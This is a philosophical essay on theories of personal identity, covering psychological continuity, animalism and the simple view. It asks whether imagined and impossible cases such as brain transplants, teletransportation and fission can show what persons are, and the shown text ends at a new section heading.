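# Whether Impossible Thought Experiments Can Show What Persons Are, and What This Means for Copied and Uploaded Minds

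## Theories of personal identity and the imagined cases used to test them

Personal identity is a topic in metaphysics, the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what things fundamentally are. Its central problem is what it takes for a person to continue existing over time. The problem has long mattered to people who hope for life after death, because they need to know what would make a being in the next world the same individual as the one who died. More recently, it has come to matter for proposals to copy a human brain into a computer. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have worked on the problem largely by inventing stories in which souls change bodies, surgeons put a brain into another person's skull, or a machine builds a duplicate of a traveller on another planet. None of these things has happened, and some may be impossible.

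The word "identity" has several senses. Rory Madden (2024) notes in *Personal Identity and the Self* that social psychologists use it for a role or status that has special significance for someone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) uses billiard balls to distinguish two other senses. Two white balls may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer resembles its earlier self, but it is numerically identical to it, meaning that they are one and the same ball. A family that says "he hasn't been the same person since the accident" is describing a qualitative change and assumes that he is still numerically the same man.

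Persistence is a matter of numerical identity. If a woman points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me", what makes her that child rather than the one in the next seat? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, which gives this example, also puts the question in general terms. Take a person, x, at one time and something, y, at an earlier or later time. What would have to be true for x and y to be one thing? Here y can be anything, because a theory of persistence should settle whether someone could once have been an embryo, or could live on with no mental life at all. How people find out who is who is a separate question. Matching fingerprints may convince a court that the defendant is the burglar, but they are not what makes the two the same person.

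### Three theories

On the psychological view, a person persists through continuity of memory, character, intention and other mental features, so whoever inherits these features in the right way is that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century hold some version of this view.

Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism and persists as organisms do, through bodily continuity that need not involve any psychology. They can say that the twelve-week foetus in an ultrasound picture will one day learn to speak. Defenders of the psychological view find this harder to say, because no adult has any mental continuity with a foetus that young.

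On the simple view, personal identity is a further fact that neither bodily nor mental continuity determines. Some defenders think this fact is the presence of a soul. Others, such as Trenton Merricks, claim only that continuity is evidence of persistence and does not guarantee it.

The psychological view cannot define identity by memory alone. Suppose a student pays a library fine, a middle-aged lawyer remembers paying it, and an old woman remembers the lawyer's career but nothing of her own youth. If memory alone made identity, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the old woman would not be the student. That is impossible, because if x is y and y is z, then x is z. To fix this, Parfit first counts the direct mental links between a person on one day and a person on the next: memories, intentions that lead to later acts, and lasting beliefs and desires.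 The two are strongly connected if they have at least half as many links as hold from day to day in the lives of nearly all actual people. He then defines psychological continuity as an overlapping chain of strong connections. Such a chain can link the old woman to the student even though no single memory does.

Parfit also asks what may cause the psychological links. On a narrow version of the view, they must have their normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain. On a wide version, any reliable cause is enough, and on the widest version, any cause at all. In everyday life nobody has to choose between these versions, because the person always has the same brain.

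Ordinary experience also gives little help in choosing between the theories. A person's body, brain and mental life normally stay together, so an animalist and a defender of the psychological view will agree about whether the person who gets off a train is the one who got on. Parfit remarks that holders of the rival views would begin to disagree about living people only if something like his teletransporter came into use. Illness sometimes ends a person's mental life while the organism lives on in a vegetative state. But the theories differ most sharply about a mental life that continues without its organism, and ordinary experience offers no example of that.

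Philosophers test theories of personal identity using the method of cases. They imagine an event about which the theories disagree, ask whether the person in the story survives, and count the answer in favour of any theory that agrees with it. This answer is a verdict, the judgement someone makes about the case before applying any theory. Philosophers often call it an intuition. Parfit observes in *The unimportance of identity* that most of the cases the rival sides appeal to are purely imaginary.

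### Four cases

The oldest of the four cases comes from a chapter that John Locke added to *An essay concerning human understanding* in 1694. The soul of a prince, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Locke writes that everyone sees the result would be the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the prince's actions". But he would not be the same man, because by "man" Locke means the living human animal. To everyone but himself, he would still be the cobbler. Locke meant the case to support a psychological view. The soul matters in it only because it carries the prince's consciousness, for Locke also argues that someone who had the soul of Nestor, a hero of the Trojan war, but remembered nothing Nestor did would not be Nestor.

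Sydney Shoemaker's 1963 version uses surgery instead of souls, so it doesn't depend on the reader believing in souls. Surgeons take out the brains of two patients, Brown and Robinson, to remove tumours, and mistakenly put Brown's brain into Robinson's head. The man who wakes up, whom Shoemaker calls Brownson, has Robinson's body but claims to be Brown and describes Brown's past in detail as his own. The online essay *can the self transfer bodies* quotes Shoemaker as finding it "hard to resist the conclusion" that we ought to believe Brownson, because he remembers Brown's life from the inside.

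This case supports the psychological view over animalism. An organism does not seem to go with its brain any more than it goes with its liver, so if Brown goes with his brain, he was never an organism. Madden treats this as the classic challenge to animalism. Animalists generally grant that it has force but think other considerations outweigh it, including the plain appearance that we are animals. A few avoid the conflict by arguing that a human organism can shrink to the size of its brain, be carried across the room and acquire new parts.

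Brownson, however, has Brown's brain as well as his memories, so the case doesn't show which of the two would make him Brown. In Parfit's teletransporter case, the memories continue without the original brain. A traveller on Earth steps into a cubicle and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact states of all his cells. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where a machine builds a brain and body just like his out of new matter. The Replica, as Parfit calls him, remembers pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave. In a second version, the Branch-Line Case, an improved scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart. He has a few days to live and can talk over a video link to his Replica, who has forty years ahead of him.

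If the Replica in the first version is the traveller, then mental continuity is enough for a person to survive without any of the original matter. Wide versions of the psychological view imply that it is enough, while animalists and defenders of the narrow version reject this. Among psychological theorists, Shoemaker thought that a person could move to another body if someone copied the mental contents of one brain into another, and Peter Unger thought not. Parfit considers the answer less important than they do, because he thinks destruction and replication would be about as good as ordinary survival even if the Replica is someone else.

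The fourth case, fission, poses a problem for the psychological view. It builds on a real operation. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing one of the two hemispheres of the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain on which mental life largely depends, and the patient lives on with the other. Suppose surgeons transplanted the remaining hemisphere into an empty head. Anyone who sided with Brownson should say that the patient goes with it. Now suppose they instead saved both hemispheres and transplanted each into a different head, a variation that a speaker in the Gifford Lectures credits to David Wiggins.

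There are now two people, called Lefty and Righty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and each has inherited the patient's mental life. If inheriting it is enough for identity, the patient is both Lefty and Righty. But Lefty and Righty are not identical to each other, so the patient cannot be both. Many who hold the psychological view respond that continuity preserves identity only if it does not branch, and Parfit uses the case to argue that identity is not what matters in survival. An animalist can reply that the patient is neither of them but the organism that the surgeons left without a cerebrum. Fission causes the least trouble for the simple view, whose defenders can say that one of the two may well be the patient even though no fact about brains or memories settles which.

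### Kinds of impossibility

A case is technically impossible when only a lack of skill or equipment prevents it. It is physically impossible when the laws of nature rule it out, as they rule out solid iron that floats on water. Parfit makes the same distinction and calls cases of the second kind "deeply" impossible. A third, stricter category goes beyond his two. A case is metaphysically impossible when the nature of the things in it rules it out, whatever the laws of nature might be. Water without hydrogen is a stock example. Given that water is H2O, a liquid with no hydrogen would be something else, however much it looked and tasted like water. Nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the word "water". Madden notes that Saul Kripke's work removed the general obstacles to thinking that empirical inquiry can reveal what things essentially are. A story may therefore seem coherent to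 its readers and still describe something that could not happen.

The brain transplant is the least far-fetched of the four cases. Surgeons cannot connect a brain to a new spinal cord, but no known law of nature forbids it, and Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, cited experiments that had moved cells from one mammal's brain to another's. Fission comes close, since surgeons already perform the first step. But the two hemispheres share a single brain stem, so each would have to work with the stem in its new head, and nobody has shown that a lone hemisphere could do so and still sustain the mental life it had before.

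The teletransporter is harder to classify. Parfit concedes that exact copying of a brain will "obviously remain impossible", yet he calls it merely technically impossible. This stretches the term, since better equipment could remove a merely technical obstacle. The correct classification depends largely on how exact the copy must be. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reading the complete state of an unknown system, so a copy exact to the last particle is physically impossible, but one exact enough to preserve memory and character may be physically possible.

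Whether the case of the prince and the cobbler is possible depends on what does the thinking in us. If it is an immaterial soul that any body could house, the exchange is metaphysically possible, though it may break a law of nature. If thinking is something that a particular brain does, there is nothing to move from one man to the other, and the case is metaphysically impossible. Locke asked readers to pardon his strange suppositions because we do not know the nature of the thinking thing, and admitted that if we did, "we might see the absurdity" of some of them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *personal identity* takes him to have offered such cases as compatible with our partial understanding of things, and not necessarily as real possibilities.

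The surgical cases raise the same problem as Locke's, because an operation may be possible even when its result, as we would naturally describe it, is not. Surgeons might one day put Brown's brain into Robinson's head. But if most animalists are right about organisms, "Brown wakes up in Robinson's body" describes something metaphysically impossible, because no organism could move from one body to another in this way. Calling the case possible under that description therefore assumes that these animalists are wrong. A neutral description would include only where the brain went and what the man says when he wakes.

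Readers still give verdicts on these stories, often firm ones, but philosophers disagree about whether the verdicts are evidence about persons, about our concept of a person, or about neither. Perhaps a reader who believes Brownson's claim to be Brown has recognised something about persons, which animalists would then have to explain. Or perhaps the reader has only shown how he applies the concept of a person. Locke himself advised settling the ideas of man and person first, and expected little difficulty about sameness after that. Parfit thought that his cases revealed our beliefs rather than our concepts, and he argued that those beliefs are false. A pair of cases by Bernard Williams also suggests that people may be responding to the way the story is told.

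## The case for learning from impossible cases

Most adults use the phrase "same person" correctly every day, though few could define it. Defenders of the method of cases often start from this fact. They argue that anyone who has mastered a concept implicitly knows when it applies, even without being able to state the rule. Such a person can apply the concept to imagined situations as well as real ones, so a philosopher can collect these judgements and infer the rule from them.

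Judgements about real situations can't show whether body or mental life guides our use of "same person", because the two normally stay together. *Morals, Metaphysics and The Method of Cases* (Beck 2010) quotes Locke's admission that in ordinary speech "same person" and "same man" stand for one thing. Locke's case of the prince and the cobbler separates body from mental life by putting the prince's mind in the cobbler's body. A reader who says that the result is the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler shows that he has two concepts where he may have thought he had one. Leibniz, replying to Locke, allowed that such "bizarre fictions" can help theorists understand what our ideas contain.

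In *Transplant Thought-Experiments* (2014), Beck argues that verdicts of this kind can refute a theory but do little to confirm one. Bernard Williams favoured the view that a person cannot persist without his body. Because this view makes keeping the same body necessary, a single case in which we readily apply "same person" to someone with a new body is enough to show that our concept has no such requirement. This supports the psychological view only indirectly, by weakening its rival, and other cases may still count against it.

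Sydney Shoemaker tried to learn more from the concept of a person by imagining a society whose members routinely use a machine to transfer all of a person's brain states to a new body. They assume in all their social practices that the person survives. They call the same things persons as we do, describe persons in the same way and attach the same consequences to being the same person, which suggests that they mean what we mean by the word. Shoemaker saw no clear sense in which they could be wrong about a matter of fact. If they are right, and mean what we mean, then we too should say that a person survives the transfer.

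The weak step is the claim that Shoemaker's body-changers could not be wrong. Beck, arguing against a different theory, imagines a society in which surgeons move a woman's cerebrum into another body and everyone treats the living body left behind as the original woman. The recipient keeps coming to the hospital to plead with them, and they eventually take out a restraining order against her. Beck finds it obvious that these people are monstrously mistaken about who is who. If he is right, a society's agreement cannot settle who survives, and the body-changers might be mistaken too.

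The argument from mastery also needs the verdicts to come from the concept itself. Beck discusses an experiment in which shoppers compared identical items of clothing. They tended to prefer the ones on the right, but nearly all denied that position had influenced them. Beck answers that the method only requires people to report their judgement sincerely, not to know why they judge as they do or to predict how they would behave if the story came true. But he also sets aside verdicts that rest on irrelevant factors, and the shoppers did not know that one was affecting them. Sincerity is therefore not enough, and somebody has to check whether the verdict changes when the story is told differently.

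If the argument works, it establishes what our concept of a person requires, and Beck claims no more than this. He thinks imagined cases cannot show whether anything in the world fits the concept. Mark Johnston doubts the argument's starting point, that everyday mastery of the concept extends to bizarre cases at all.

### Changing one thing at a time

Daniel Kolak claimed in 1993 that a properly imagined case about persons lets us leave out every factor except the one we are examining. Experimenters have the same aim. Researchers testing a painkiller, for example, try to make two groups of patients alike in everything but the drug. They never quite manage it, but a philosopher can stipulate that everything else is the same.

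Parfit takes this further than any laboratory could. In his Physical Spectrum, scientists replace some proportion of the cells in his brain and body, from none to all, with exact duplicates. In every version, the person who wakes up has Parfit's memories and character. In his Psychological Spectrum, which he adapted from Williams, the patient keeps his brain while a surgeon flips a series of switches. Each switch replaces a few memories with apparent memories of being Napoleon, or slightly alters the patient's character. When every switch has been flipped, none of the patient's original psychology is left.

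These series challenge some theories that a single case would not. Suppose someone thinks that a man is still himself after 1% of his cells are replaced, but that replacing all of them leaves only a replica. They must then accept either that the original man ceases to exist at some exact percentage, or that in some cases the question "Am I about to die?" has no answer. Parfit thinks most people find both hard to believe.

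He also points out that performing the operations would not help. Whatever the percentage, the man who woke up would be inclined to believe that he was Parfit, so his testimony would not settle whether he was. The comparison with experiments fails here because researchers in a drug trial can measure the patients' pain, while in an imagined case there is nothing to measure except the reader's verdict. Careful control can therefore show which factors the verdict depends on, which is worth knowing, but not whether the verdict is correct.

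The control may also be less complete than Kolak supposed. Shaun Nichols suspects that imagination responds in a peculiar way to stories that use the word "I", and Parfit tells the teletransporter story in the first person. In *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity*, Omoge (2023) defends using cases that avoid "I".

### When impossibility matters

Some of these cases could never happen. Whether this matters, Parfit writes, "depends entirely on our question". His example is Einstein, who asked what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light at the speed of light. This is deeply impossible in Parfit's sense, because it would break the laws of nature, but the case was still instructive. A traveller who kept pace with the beam ought to see a light wave standing still, but according to the equations of electromagnetism, light cannot stand still in empty space, so something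 in the physics of the time had to be wrong.

For each of his impossible cases, Parfit asks whether the obstacle bears on the claim he is defending. Most of the operations in the Physical Spectrum will remain impossible, but he uses them to find out what we believe about ourselves, and we can discover that by imagining things that will never happen. Fission will probably remain impossible too, because surgeons would have to divide the lower brain as well as the two hemispheres, and the lower brain would be unlikely to work properly afterwards. Parfit thinks this doesn't matter, because he sees no connection between that obstacle and any view about what persons are.

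He says it would have been different if a person's consciousness could not divide into two separate streams, because that might have supported the view that each of us is an indivisible soul, one of the views he uses fission to attack. But he thinks consciousness has divided in some actual patients, so he does not regard this as an obstacle.

The rule is sensible but hard to apply impartially. An animalist might disagree with Parfit about the lower brain, which controls breathing and helps regulate the heartbeat. If we are organisms, and a human organism needs its lower brain to survive, then the fact that the lower brain cannot be halved is a good reason to doubt that a person could divide. Parfit can dismiss this obstacle as irrelevant only if he has already set aside the view that we are organisms.

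Einstein's example also gives Parfit only limited support. Einstein could work out from accepted equations that something was wrong with what the traveller would see, but nobody has equations for determining whether the Replica on Mars is the traveller from Earth. So if Parfit's argument succeeds, it shows that we shouldn't dismiss a case merely because it is impossible, but we still need some reason to trust what people say about it.

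### Judging imagined cases as ordinary reasoning

Timothy Williamson (2005), in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, argues that we judge imagined cases using our general ability to handle counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have been true if things had been different. He rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that these judgments require a special faculty of rational intuition. If our general ability is reliable enough elsewhere, its use in philosophy is not especially mysterious.

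His *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals* (2007) describes how the ability works. A walker in the mountains sees a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would have gone if the bush had not been there. She pictures it bouncing down the slope and concludes that it would have ended up in the lake. She could have pictured it looping the loop, but what she sees of the slope and her sense of how things move constrain her imagination. She might be wrong, but Williamson thinks people often know such things, and that anyone who denies it must also give up a great deal of everyday and scientific knowledge. A doctor uses the same kind of reasoning when she says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have had just the symptoms he has now.

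The question of whether Brownson is Brown seems different in kind from the question of where a rock would land. We can predict what Brownson will say when he wakes up, but we do not find out who he is by making a further prediction. Williamson's account covers this sort of question too. Suppose we wonder whether a party would have counted as large with twelve guests. We imagine the party and make the same kind of judgement we would make if we were there, rather than predicting what the guests would cause.

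On this account, an argument from the Brownson case needs two premises. The first is that the operation and its aftermath, described neutrally, could happen. The second is that if they did, the man who woke up would be Brown and would have a different body. It follows that Brown could exist with a different body, so a person does not need to keep the same one. If the premises are true, this is a conclusion about persons and not just about our concept of them, so Williamson's defence would show more than the argument from mastery would.

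Ichikawa objects that counterfactuals like the second premise are too easily false and too difficult to know, because no story mentions everything. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. We judge that she has a true belief about the time, and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. If the events in the story had really happened, though, she might also have looked at her phone a moment before, and then she would have known. A detail nobody had in mind would make the counterfactual false, although the lesson of the story seems unaffected.

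Geddes, in *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, defends a modified version of Williamson's account that appeals to what a situation would normally suffice for. This lets us ignore the phone. It works well for clocks because we know a good deal about how people normally tell the time, but we know much less about what is normal for someone who wakes up with another person's brain. Williamson also gives a real example of justified true belief without knowledge, to show that it matters little that the usual examples are imaginary, but nobody can yet give a real example of a case like Brownson's.

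The account also doesn't help with metaphysically impossible cases. On the treatment Williamson adopts, a counterfactual is automatically true if its "if" clause describes something metaphysically impossible. Suppose no soul could move from a prince to a cobbler. Then it is true that if one had done so, the result would have been the prince, and also true that the result would not have been the prince, so we learn nothing about persons from either statement. Before relying on a verdict about a case, we need some reason to think the case is metaphysically possible, even if it would violate the laws of nature.

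### Verdicts and contradictions

All of these defences are meant to justify relying on verdicts, but some imagined cases do not depend on verdicts. Beck distinguishes cases that elicit a verdict from cases that expose a contradiction within a theory, and warns that doubts about verdicts do not apply to the second kind. His model for the second kind is a story by Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. Years later, as a young officer, he captures an enemy standard, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. The student who paid the library fine is a modern version of this story.

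Reid argued against Locke's theory, read as saying that a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if the later one remembers the earlier one's experiences. His argument runs as follows.

1. The officer remembers the flogging, so the officer is the boy.
2. The general remembers capturing the standard, so the general is the officer.
3. If the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy.
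4. The general does not remember the flogging, so the general is not the boy.

The last two steps contradict each other. Steps 1, 2 and 4 come from the theory, and step 3 comes from the logic of identity. We never have to decide for ourselves who the general is, so the argument doesn't depend on whether our verdicts are reliable. The story is also an ordinary one, since people often forget their schooldays.

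If such an argument works, it shows that a theory is false as it stands, but not which theory should replace it. Parfit avoids the contradiction by requiring only overlapping chains of memory, so he can drop the claim behind step 4, that the general must remember the flogging himself. An animalist would say that memory isn't what makes the three the same person.

Beck thinks that Parfit's fission case belongs with Reid's officer, and that critics have gone wrong by failing to see this. In fission, the psychological view seems to make one patient identical to two people. But this contradiction depends on verdicts a little more than Reid's does, because someone could avoid it by claiming that Lefty and Righty are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit grants that this is conceivable, then imagines the two meeting after many years, failing to recognise each other and playing tennis.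 We would have to say that one person was playing against himself while believing he faced a stranger. Parfit rejects this because of what we mean by "person", and in doing so he relies on a verdict about a very strange case.

The fission objection also depends on fission being possible, whereas Reid could take the possibility of his case for granted. A theory of what persons are only has to be consistent about what could happen to them. If just the surgery is impossible, the contradiction still counts against the theory. But if it is metaphysically impossible for one person's mental life to continue in two people at once, psychological continuity never branches, and the theory never implies that one person is two.

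## The objection that impossible cases leave too much unspecified

Parfit describes the teletransporter in a few sentences, and readers decide whether the traveller survives. In *Real people* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes argued that such descriptions leave out too much for anyone to judge. Alfonso Muñoz-Corcuera's *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) explains that she treated thought experiments as a limiting case of real experiments. A scientist changes one factor and holds the rest fixed, because otherwise she can't tell what produced the result. Someone who imagines a world like ours except that people teleport must likewise know that everything else relevant has stayed the same.

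Her main example was a world where people split in two. Beck quotes several questions that she thought anyone telling the story must answer. How often do people split, and can they predict or prevent it? Is there such a thing as marriage, and how does it work? What happens to a university that doubles in size every few days? If we ask what we would say in their world, she wrote, "who, now, are 'we'?" She thought we could not put ourselves in the place of the people who live there until we knew the answers to such questions.

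If these cases leave too much unspecified, that would explain why philosophers disagree so much about them. Each reader fills in the missing details as seems appropriate, as readers of novels do. Two people who give different verdicts on a person splitting in two may have pictured different societies.

Wilkes did not think a longer story would solve the problem either. Human biology rules out the splitting in the world as we know it. If we change one biological fact, we have to change others too, because they depend on one another, and we soon have creatures who are no longer human beings. We have no idea what we would say about them. Like Parfit, she allowed that an impossibility is harmless if it has no bearing on the question, but she thought human biology plainly bears on what human beings can survive. She advised giving up imagined cases and studying real clinical ones.

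Beck replies that Wilkes mistakes "us" for "them". People in a world of frequent splitting might well have a different concept of a person, and we can't predict what it would be, but readers only have to apply their own concept to that world, as they do when watching science fiction. The story also doesn't need frequent splitting, since universities and marriage can stay as they are if one person splits once. Marya Schechtman, who thinks that being a person depends partly on how others treat you, claims that we wouldn't know how to react even to a single doubling. Beck (2016) answers in *Reconsidering a transplant* that we might be baffled if it happened and still understand the story perfectly well now.

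Beck also argues that critics wrongly expect thought experiments to confirm theories. Williams complained that body-swap stories are artificially neat. If the storyteller had stopped halfway, with one of the two people unchanged, or gone on to produce several people with the same memories, we would have been less sure what to say. Beck grants that such variations may be a problem for the psychological view, but he argues that the original story still counts against Williams's own view. He thinks Wilkes's demand for detail would make sense only if the story had to prove a theory true.

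Muñoz-Corcuera finds neither reply convincing. In his reading, Wilkes always meant us to use our own concept, and she wanted details so that we could tell which change we were reacting to. That matters whether the case is meant to confirm or refute a theory. A reader might judge that someone survives without psychological continuity, but the story may also have changed the person's body or society, and one of those changes may have made up for the loss.

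Beck's argument is stronger than Wilkes's when the target is a claim of necessity. If a theory holds that nobody can survive without psychological continuity, a single survivor without it refutes the theory, whatever made up for the loss. An omitted detail still matters if learning it would lead the reader to withdraw the verdict, or if leaving it out hides that the case could not happen. Wilkes's questions about universities don't seem to identify an omission of either kind, but her point about biology may.

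### Three standards from the laboratory

Lukas Meier developed the comparison with experiments further in 2022. He thinks many philosophical thought experiments are harmless because they rely on facts that everybody knows. When a philosopher asks whether to divert a runaway trolley, we know how railway switches work and can go straight to the moral question. Stories about personal identity often change the facts, and Meier argues that they must then meet the standards scientists set for real experiments. Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, summarises Meier's complaint before defending some of the cases Meier attacks.

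Meier's first standard is objectivity, which requires that nothing influence the result except the factor under study. Bathroom scales, for example, should respond only to a person's weight. The teletransporter fails this test, in Meier's view, because it would change far more than how people travel. An operator could store the signal for a hundred years before sending it, and the traveller would step out no older than when he left. Parents could spend so long in storage that they came out younger than their children. It would also be unclear whether someone died when the last living copy died or only when somebody erased the last record. Meier thinks that with so many changes at once, we can't tell which one a reader's verdict reflects. Laboratory researchers can use control groups, blinding and randomisation to deal with unwanted influences, but he doubts that any of these would help with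 an imagined world.

He is right that the machine would transform society, but that doesn't show that the transformation affects the verdict. Parfit's signal leaves at once and reaches Mars in three minutes, so a reader can judge that journey without deciding what to think about a century in storage. The question about death, however, is closely tied to the one Parfit designed the story to raise, which is whether the traveller dies when the scanner destroys his body, so we can hardly expect Parfit to have settled it in advance.

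An experiment also has to be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result whoever carries it out. Meier observes that philosophers usually stick to their own verdicts but disagree with each other. He contrasts this with Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies, which is so simple that everyone pictures much the same thing. The further a story is from the actual world, the more gaps it leaves and the less ordinary knowledge helps to fill them. Readers fill the rest from their own philosophical beliefs and cultural background, so different readers carry out different experiments. They often don't notice that they are doing this, so they can't compare their assumptions afterwards.

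But disagreement alone can't show that a story is underspecified, because readers could picture exactly the same events and still disagree. An animalist and a defender of the wide psychological view may agree about every cell in the Replica's body and everything he will say, yet disagree about whether he is the traveller. More detail would not settle this. There is also some evidence that individuals are consistent, since *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports surveys in which people did not contradict themselves across a pair of cases modelled on Williams's.

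Finally, an experiment is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Meier's example of an invalid one is a story by Peter Unger. Surgeons cut half of a brain in two and fit the cut surfaces with radio transceivers so the pieces can keep communicating. They keep dividing the largest remaining piece until every neuron sits in its own dish, with a device handling all the messages between the neurons. At any stage they can move the pieces miles apart. Unger asks whether he would still exist in this scattered condition.

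Unger's story is supposed to tell us about people like us in a world with slightly better technology. But to answer his question, we have to assume that surgeons can divide brain tissue repeatedly without loss of function, and that a machine can extract information from each tiny piece and pass it on without delay. Meier compares this to weighing yourself on the moon, where the scales show a different weight, except that Unger has also changed how the brain works.

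The objection is strong against Unger's case. The case could still count against the claim that a person can't be in several places at once, but only if a mind could survive having its neurons scattered. Whether it could might depend on how the neurons interact, which Unger asks us to take for granted.

### Assumptions about brains and bodies

Meier thinks the Brownson case is much less remote, since a world with brain transplants might otherwise be much like ours. He objects that Shoemaker assumes Brown's brain would produce Brown's memories, tastes and mannerisms in Robinson's body. A brain constantly exchanges signals and chemicals with the rest of the body through nerves, hormones and blood. Nothing in the story rules out that a brain in someone else's body would produce no mental life at all. Meier concludes that Shoemaker begs the question against animalism, because the dispute is about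 whether a person could leave his organism behind.

The charge of begging the question seems too strong. An animalist can accept that Brownson would talk and act like Brown while denying that he is Brown. Eric Olson, a leading animalist, admits that he feels drawn to the opposite verdict about a similar operation. Shoemaker assumes an empirical claim about brains that could be true whichever theory of persons is correct. Meier himself notes that recent findings seem to support it, but his point that nobody can establish such a claim by imagining it still stands.

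Beck also argues that even if my way of thinking depends on my body, it may need only a body of the same type, so philosophers can stipulate that the recipient is an identical twin. Schechtman uses a clone. Meier replies that even identical twins differ slightly, and that only empirical work can show how much this matters. That is true, but illness, ageing and amputation often change a person's body more than twins differ from each other, and we don't usually conclude that somebody else has taken that person's place.

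Fission raises a more serious problem. In the version Meier discusses, surgeons divide Parfit's whole brain and put half into the body of each of his two brothers. The brainstem contains a network called the ascending reticular activating system, which regulates wakefulness, and destroying it causes irreversible coma. Unlike the cerebrum, the brainstem is not a pair of halves. Its parts work together and serve both hemispheres, so surgeons could not make two working brainstems out of one even with better instruments. Meier therefore considers the operation physically impossible, whereas Parfit had called the obstacle merely technical. Surgeons have cut the connections between patients' hemispheres, but that operation leaves the brainstem intact, so it does not show that fission is possible. Moving only the hemispheres would avoid dividing the brainstem, but it is unclear whether a lone hemisphere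 could work with another person's brainstem.

### Wagner's modal scepticism

In *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* (2022), Nils-Frederic Wagner worries about doctors and ethicists relying on theories that philosophers have defended with such cases. Suppose a woman signs an advance directive, which says how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. Alzheimer's disease later destroys most of her memories. If brain-transplant stories have shown that the psychological view is correct, the patient may not be the woman who signed, and the directive may have no authority over the patient's care. Wagner thinks we shouldn't settle such a matter by imagining an operation that can't take place.

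He calls his position "moderate modal skepticism". He doubts that we can draw conclusions about real people from what happens in merely possible worlds. His skepticism is moderate because he accepts imagined cases that respect the facts about real people, such as Reid's story of the forgetful general. He objects only to cases that violate these facts, which in his view include teletransportation, fission and brain transplants.

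He argues that our concept of a person developed in a world where people don't divide, and that we would have developed a different concept if they did. A verdict about people who divide is therefore about a different kind of being, and someone who applies it to actual patients is no longer talking about the same thing. Wagner adds that many philosophers regard persons as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. If so, he argues, we can't expect to learn about persons by removing them from their natural surroundings.

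The appeal to natural kinds supports the opposite conclusion. Gold is a natural kind, and chemists learn about it by exposing it to temperatures and pressures never found in a mine, where it remains gold. If we change the surroundings, we are still studying gold, or persons, unless being gold or being a person depends on the particular fact we changed.

For transplants, Wagner does offer some evidence of such dependence. He cites theories of embodied cognition, which hold that much of our thinking depends on the body beyond the brain, and research suggesting that the immune system may reject even small amounts of foreign brain tissue. As Beck points out, the immune problem disappears if the new body is a clone. The problem of embodied cognition also becomes much less serious. Wagner concedes in a footnote that we don't know what future science will make possible, so he doesn't want to dismiss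 these verdicts entirely.

In an earlier exchange with Beck, he raised a different worry. Someone might say she would quit her job if she won the lottery, then win and find she doesn't want to. Similarly, we might now say that the person who receives the cerebrum is the original patient, but change our minds once surgeons performed the operation. Beck answers that this would only show how people's thinking changes with their circumstances, and he wants to know what we think now.

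Beck accepts that this limits him to conclusions about our concept. Wagner's rejoinder, *Brain transplants and possible worlds*, remarks that most contemporary philosophers choose science over intuitions when they have to choose. But it isn't obvious that they have to. Neuroscientists may one day find out whether Brown's brain would work in Robinson's head, but they would still need some theory of persons to decide whether the man who woke up was Brown.

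### Judging stories by how well we can picture them

Muñoz-Corcuera thinks Wilkes found a real problem but was wrong to treat it as fatal. He draws on the view, set out in Rachel Cooper's *Thought Experiments*, that a thought experiment is a way of building a mental model. In Cooper's version, thinkers adjust their picture of the world to fit a "what if" question and see whether the result is consistent. Tamar Gendler gives the example of being asked whether four elephants would fit in your neighbour's living room. You picture the room, mentally clear out the furniture and try to arrange the elephants, and you can see the answer without a formal argument.

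With persons, the question is whether our concept still applies to the situation we have modelled. Muñoz-Corcuera gives the example of a Martian that splits like an amoeba. If we don't know whether Martians have minds or a society, we have no basis for judging whether the concept applies. A neighbour with amnesia presents no such difficulty, since a neighbour could develop amnesia tomorrow. Most philosophical cases lie between these two, and he proposes that we trust a verdict more when the situation resembles ours in the respects that matter for using the concept. He doesn't require the mechanism to be realistic, and he accepts magic in the story of the prince and the cobbler.

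He particularly admires a story of Schechtman's in which an environmental toxin destroys people's organs. Surgeons learn to replace livers with cloned ones, then other organs, and eventually move each patient's cerebrum into a complete cloned body. The patients go back to their families and jobs. Since life is otherwise much as it is now, he thinks we can apply our concept without hesitation and conclude that the patients survive. He trusts Beck's story of the woman with the restraining order much less. He asks why a society would transplant her cerebrum and then ignore the recipient, and he doubts that its members are persons if they act for no reason.

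This last doubt seems excessive, since real hospitals keep patients alive in vegetative states and have reasons for doing so. Details can also influence readers unfairly. In Schechtman's story, everybody calls the operation a "full body transplant" and assumes that the patient survives, which may make readers more confident in the verdict without giving them more reason to believe it. Muñoz-Corcuera also admits that the proposal doesn't solve an old problem, which is that we don't know exactly which respects matter for using the concept. He can accept magic because he thinks the cause of psychological continuity doesn't matter to our concept, but a defender of the narrow psychological view would disagree.

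Muñoz-Corcuera's later work shows that a well-described case need not settle much. *The Transplant Intuition as an Argument for the Biological Approach* (2023) argues from our understanding of brain death that either we should reject the verdict that a person goes where their cerebrum goes, or the psychological view loses one of its main attractions, its ability to explain what matters in survival.

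### What a brain transplant leaves out

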